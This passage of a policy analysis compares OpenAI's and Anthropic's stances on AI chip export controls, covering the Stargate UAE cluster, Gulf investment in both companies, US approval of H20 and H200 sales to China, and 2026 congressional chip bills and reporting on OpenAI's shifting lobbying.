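| Free markets | 1 point out of 4 for owning property and running a business without interference | Weak |
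| Users' freedom to direct AI | 1 out of 4 for expressing personal views without fear of surveillance or punishment | Fails |
| Limits on government control through AI | 0 out of 6 on state surveillance online; 0 out of 4 for an independent judiciary | Fails |
| Low risk of diversion | Promises to the US government; American companies operate the cluster | Depends on enforcement |

The indexes do not measure AI policy, and the government could leave ChatGPT users alone, but its record on online speech makes that hard to count on. In March 2025, the month of OpenAI's proposal, the UAE's Supreme Court upheld 15-year prison sentences for five human rights defenders, including the blogger Ahmed Mansoor. Freedom House reports that the authorities had accused them of using online writing to support a terrorist organisation, and that the mass trial lacked due process. Users in such a country have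 good reason to be careful about what they ask a chatbot, regardless of what the software allows.

The UAE does better on preventing chip diversion. In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI and Oracle's control of the cluster should also make the chips harder to divert. But these safeguards address a different danger from the one in OpenAI's principles. An American company can keep full control of its chips and still sell AI services to the Emirati state. That is roughly the plan. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models.

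On this evidence, the UAE would not qualify for Tier 1 unless Washington accepted a promise in place of a good record or admitted it as an ally. When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, Altman called the program an effort to work with "allies and partners" (Gulf Business, *Stargate UAE*). That description fits the UAE much better than "democratic" does.

### The argument over authoritarian hosts

OpenAI offered its program as an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use "to consolidate power", yet it chose an authoritarian government as its first partner. G42, its corporate partner in the UAE, is also unusually close to the state's security services, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

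Anthropic had warned about such deals two months before OpenAI launched the program. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic said that authoritarian regimes were already courting American AI companies with offers of plentiful, cheap energy. The text named no country, but a footnote cited two articles on data centres in the Middle East. Anthropic feared that companies would develop models or store their weights in these countries. The host might then steal the technology, build AI without proper security, or threaten to cut off the data centres to get its way. Anthropic proposed making it easier to build in the United States, with 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

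OpenAI's security paper addresses part of this concern. If the company controls who can access its models and keeps its most advanced infrastructure in America, a host country can steal less and has less leverage over the company. Anthropic was right about the risk of disruption, but the disruption came from Iran. A democracy within range of the same missiles would have been just as exposed, so the war is a stronger argument against building in the Gulf than against building in autocracies.

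OpenAI mainly replies to the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that these countries will get AI from someone. Lehane told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that there was "a window" in which to win over much of the world. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) says that building enough infrastructure is vital to ensuring that AI around the world runs on American rather than Chinese technology.

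The Emirati promise to cut AI ties with China is good evidence for part of this reply. American chips were valuable enough to change another government's policy, and refusing to sell them would have given up that leverage. It is less clear that the UAE could have built anything similar without American help, given how few chips Huawei can make. The US government could therefore have asked for more, including limits on how the Emirati government may use the AI.

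The reply also shows only that the AI would be American. Whether it would be democratic depends on what the Emirati government does with it. OpenAI has some power over that, since it operates the models and could withdraw them. But cutting off the Emirati government for spying on its citizens would be awkward and expensive for OpenAI. Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm that is one of the owners of Stargate, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a part in a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

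### Anthropic's Gulf investors

Anthropic has also taken money from the Gulf. It had earlier turned down Saudi investment, but in a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, though this would enrich "dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He was "not thrilled" about seeking the money, but according to The American Bazaar, he thought Anthropic needed it to stay competitive, and he wanted the investments to be purely financial.

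Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then put more money into Anthropic in a $65 billion funding round in 2026 (Zawya, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). When Anthropic listed its shares that November, MGX was one of the big winners, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*. Sheikh Tahnoun therefore controls the company that is building OpenAI's cluster and chairs a fund that has profited from Anthropic's success.

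Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the memo as a betrayal of Anthropic's founding ideals. That charge is not quite right on export policy, because Anthropic had objected to developing models or storing weights in authoritarian countries, and selling shares to their governments does neither. A shareholder gets no chips and can't seize a data centre. Still, Amodei's excuse for taking Gulf rulers' money resembles OpenAI's for dealing with them. Both argue that a rival might otherwise win, though OpenAI means China and Anthropic means other AI companies. Investors who may be needed for the next funding round can also have influence without formal rights, and Anthropic would have to be willing to offend them if it wanted Washington to restrict chip sales to the Gulf.

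## How the two companies' positions moved, May 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their spring 2025 proposals for a US government that intended to keep advanced chips from China. By January 2026 it was letting Nvidia sell some of them there. Anthropic objected publicly at each step, while OpenAI said less and less about China. Reports in autumn 2026 gave two different accounts of OpenAI's position.

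### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

The Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with it, and promised "much simpler" guidance. According to the law firm Steptoe, one idea under discussion was to negotiate chip access with each government separately, perhaps as part of trade talks. Another, from former officials, was to lower the limit on orders that needed no license from about 1,700 H100s to about 500, a kind of change Anthropic had asked for. By July the administration was considering not replacing the rule at all, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*.

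The administration began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses. In August it added the condition that Nvidia pay the US Treasury 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China, which Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* expected to come to billions of dollars. Rhodium Group saw the reversal as an attempt to return to Washington's policy before October 2022 of trying to stay ahead of China while still selling to it.

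Allowing H200 sales was a much larger concession. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The rule BIS wrote in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review and capped sales of a chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers. If Americans bought a million H200s, Chinese companies could buy 500,000. The H200 does about as much arithmetic as the H100, so that many would be roughly ten times what the diffusion rule had allowed Poland or India through 2027.

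The administration argued that sales would keep Chinese companies "hooked" on American technology and slow the development of their own, Semafor reported that December. Lehane had made much the same case for selling to the rest of the world, but he left China out of his "total addressable market." Officials also took Beijing's hints that it might limit H200 purchases as a sign that imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers. They may have been right, but this is a poor argument for the policy, because Beijing can let its AI developers buy the American chips they need most and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. China would then get the computing power without becoming dependent on American technology.

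### OpenAI's wording

Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 that he was glad the diffusion rule was going, after the administration had already said it would drop it. He accepted that some constraints would be needed, but thought the United States should try to win the global spread of AI rather than stop it. Two months earlier, OpenAI had proposed keeping the rule's three tiers but changing which countries belonged to each. Still, his remark about the rule mostly concerned the middle tier, and OpenAI had never wanted caps on many of those countries.

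Altman's doubts about controls on China itself became public in August 2025. When reporters in San Francisco asked him whether it would help if fewer chips reached China, he said his instinct was that this doesn't work, according to CNBC. He said Washington might control the wrong thing, because China could build its own chip factories or find other ways around the limits. Fortune (2025) raised a similar doubt that month, calling it unclear how far the controls had slowed China, since Huawei's chips compared well with the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell there. That comparison is about quality, but Huawei's main problem has been making enough chips.

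OpenAI's formal statements changed more slowly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, compares three of them:

- In March 2025, OpenAI told the administration that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls".
- In October 2025, in a letter to the White House, it asked for looser export rules in some cases to help with AI safety testing.
- In June 2026, it proposed a federal framework for AI with a single line on the subject, a call to "strengthen export controls". The line didn't mention China.

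Stan sees a gradual softening. The October letter is weak evidence for that, because a request about safety testing has little to do with whether Nvidia should sell chips to Chinese companies. The June line is stronger evidence. "Strengthen" is, if anything, a firmer word than "keep", but the United States was by then selling H200s to China, and a company that objected could easily have said so, whereas OpenAI's line did not commit it to any particular change.

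Meanwhile, Altman continued to describe the contest as he had in his 2024 op-ed, as a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. Stan (2026) notes in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* that Altman had also used this framing in his appearances before Congress. In the op-ed, four steps followed from that choice, and one of them included export controls. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI still presented the same choice but said very little about that step.

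In September 2026 Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said she was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China on AI and called communication a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). Altman had wanted talks with China on catastrophic risks since 2024, so her position was not entirely new. A government can negotiate over safety while withholding chips, but the two aims can conflict. That July, Beijing had denounced the chip measures before Congress as a threat to global supply chains, and a company hoping for talks has some reason not to campaign for the measures.

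Altman gave his fullest recent answer on chips in an interview with "Decoded", a Politico program, in the autumn of 2026. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) published a condensed translation, *Sam Altman专访* (2026), on 14 October. In this version, Altman objects to the idea that only Americans should benefit from AI. He says much of the thinking about controls is Cold War thinking that treats chips like centrifuges for enriching uranium. He argues that AI is different because a developer can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a cable, so blocking the movement of hardware can't settle the long-term contest. He still wants the United States to have the strongest models and the most compute.

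Altman's point about cables is correct, and it shows that companies can get around hardware controls, but it doesn't show that China would do just as well with fewer chips. If a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, train a model there and send the weights home, the obvious remedy is to restrict the renting as well. Anthropic proposed measures against this in April 2025. Weights are also of limited use without chips to run them on, especially for a country that wants to run millions of copies of a model.

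### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic welcomed much of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, including its plans to speed up construction of data centres and power supply. It criticised the administration's decision that month to allow exports of the H20 chip, saying this would waste a chance to extend America's lead. Anthropic was repeating its March request for restrictions on H20 exports, which the government had since imposed and then lifted.

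In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is overdone, since chips have many harmless uses and nuclear weapons have none. But it makes clear that Amodei thinks chips should be controlled like nuclear technology, which Altman thinks is a mistake.

Anthropic was still calling for tighter controls in July 2026, when Altman renewed his pitch. It now backs several of the chip bills in Congress, and in September 2026 it left a major technology trade group because the group was trying to weaken them, according to Stan. Leaving meant giving up some influence over the group's other work, so it is better evidence of commitment than another statement would be. A year earlier, Anthropic had stopped selling its models to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and by its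 own estimate lost several hundred million dollars in revenue.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls. Chinese developers offer capable open-weight models at low prices, and *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as these models cut into their business. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese competitors to train new models and serve customers. They may also leave more chips for American buyers such as Anthropic, which needs a great many. This interest doesn't make Anthropic's security argument wrong, but it gives policymakers good reason to check the company's figures on smuggling and timelines against other sources.

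But the same interest can't explain why the two companies disagree, because OpenAI shares it. Chinese models undercut ChatGPT too, and OpenAI is at least as short of chips. If only commercial interests mattered, OpenAI would probably lobby for controls about as hard as Anthropic does.

### The chip bills in Congress

Members of both parties have tried to limit the president's freedom to approve these sales, and the White House has resisted. In November 2025 its officials urged Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act (Bloomberg, 2025, *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports*), and the final defence bill that year left the act out. Two weeks later a bipartisan group of senators proposed halting new licenses (Bloomberg, 2025, *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China*). After Trump approved the H200 sales, 14 House Democrats introduced a bill to block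 them (Roy, 2025, *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China*).

The effort gained ground in 2026. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a set of bipartisan export control bills, a sign of growing support for restrictions according to Bloomberg's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures on China to the annual defence bill, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure included in it is much more likely to pass than one that needs its own vote.

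| Measure | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on chips that need a license for China | Left out of the 2025 defence bill |
| Secure and Feasible Exports Act | Halt licenses for at least 30 months for chips better than those already approved for China | Introduced in December 2025, before the H200 decision |
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block chip sales to China, as it can with arms sales | Proposed for the 2026 defence bill |
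| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check the location of exported chips | Proposed for the 2026 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on chip-making equipment | Proposed for the 2026 defence bill |

Supporters planned to push for the restrictions after the 3 November 2026 midterm elections, in the last weeks of the old Congress, and were counting on OpenAI's help.

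### The reports of October and November 2026

On 20 October 2026 Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pressing for strict limits on chip sales to China. The account, which Stan summarises, relies on unnamed congressional aides and lobbyists with direct knowledge of the company's position. One aide said that OpenAI's officials used to be "with us on this" but that their position was now "a bit more fuzzy". The aide added that "silence is doing Nvidia's work for it".

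Politico's sources wanted OpenAI's support, so they had an obvious motive to complain that they had lost it. But they were also well placed to notice if the company stopped contacting them, and their account fits the vague line in the June framework and Altman's remarks to "Decoded". The report seems credible as a description of October, though it describes OpenAI as having gone quiet, not as lobbying against the bills.

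Three weeks later, the news was the reverse. On 13 November, *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI supports an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips. This is probably the effort to add chip measures to the defence bill, but supporting it would not necessarily mean supporting all three measures.

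Both reports can be true, because a lot happened between them. The midterms ended, and newspapers reported in early November that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had ties to an alleged Chinese spy. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Congress will investigate* that the matter could become a major concern for both parties in the next Congress. According to Tatlow (2026), in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*, the alleged spy used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that may have diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tatlow thought the romance and espionage distracted from the real problem, weak export controls. Many Republicans then signalled that they were open to a bill with tighter controls (Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*), and by 1 December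 Huang was due to face lawmakers at two appearances (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang heads to Congress as spy scandal raises security questions*, 2026). A company that had kept quiet in October to avoid a fight would have faced much less risk in speaking up by mid-November.

Alternatively, OpenAI's views may have barely moved, and it may support only the easier measures. The Chip Security Act targets diversion, and in March 2025 Lehane had proposed protections built into the hardware for riskier countries. OpenAI could back that bill without opposing the H200 sales the president had approved.

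### Why OpenAI went quiet

The simplest explanation is OpenAI's financial ties to Nvidia. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and in return it will be the site's only chip supplier. Politico's report came two months later. Lobbying against Nvidia would be risky for OpenAI, because Nvidia supplies its chips, owns part of it and guarantees its largest commitments.

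Companies that take Nvidia's money don't always stay silent on export controls. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later Amodei made his comparison with North Korea. But Anthropic also trains its models on chips from Google and Amazon, and it has received nothing from Nvidia comparable to the Ohio guarantee. As a chip buyer, OpenAI also has a reason to favour export limits. The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies priority for chips, and few of them would have gained more than OpenAI.

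The lobbyist who spoke to Politico about OpenAI's motives said "They got the message" and that there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment". The White House had already fought one chip bill, and OpenAI needs the administration's goodwill for its projects abroad, including export licenses for the Emirati cluster. OpenAI had also seen David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, publicly accuse Anthropic in October 2025 of scaring people to get regulations that suited it. Since Anthropic was already out of favour, it had less to lose by opposing the H200 sales.

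Altman is willing to disagree with Trump in public about safety. In the "Decoded" interview, as Huxiu renders it, he says the president would rather let companies regulate themselves, and he predicts that demands for a brake will grow as models improve. Chip sales are a more delicate subject, because Trump approved them personally and is close to Huang.

Another possible explanation for OpenAI's silence is that it doesn't believe the controls work. Altman expressed his doubts in August 2025, months before Nvidia's $30 billion investment and the H200 decision, so he can't have invented them to excuse the later silence. His doubts also explain why OpenAI's written support was so general, but they don't explain the timing. By Politico's account, the company openly called for strict limits through much of 2025, including months when Altman thought they wouldn't work. And if doubt were the main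 reason for going quiet, OpenAI should not have come to support the controls in November, when nothing new had emerged to suggest that hardware limits work better than Altman had thought.

If Bloomberg's report is right, politics is the best explanation. The Nvidia investment and the guarantee were the same in November as in October, and presumably so was Altman's opinion of chip controls, but the political risk of speaking up had changed. The explanations are hard to separate completely, since the scandal weakened both Nvidia and the president's case for selling its chips, and a chief executive who doubts a policy will give it up more readily under pressure. Anthropic kept asking for chip controls when the White House opposed them, and OpenAI has not yet shown that it would do the same.
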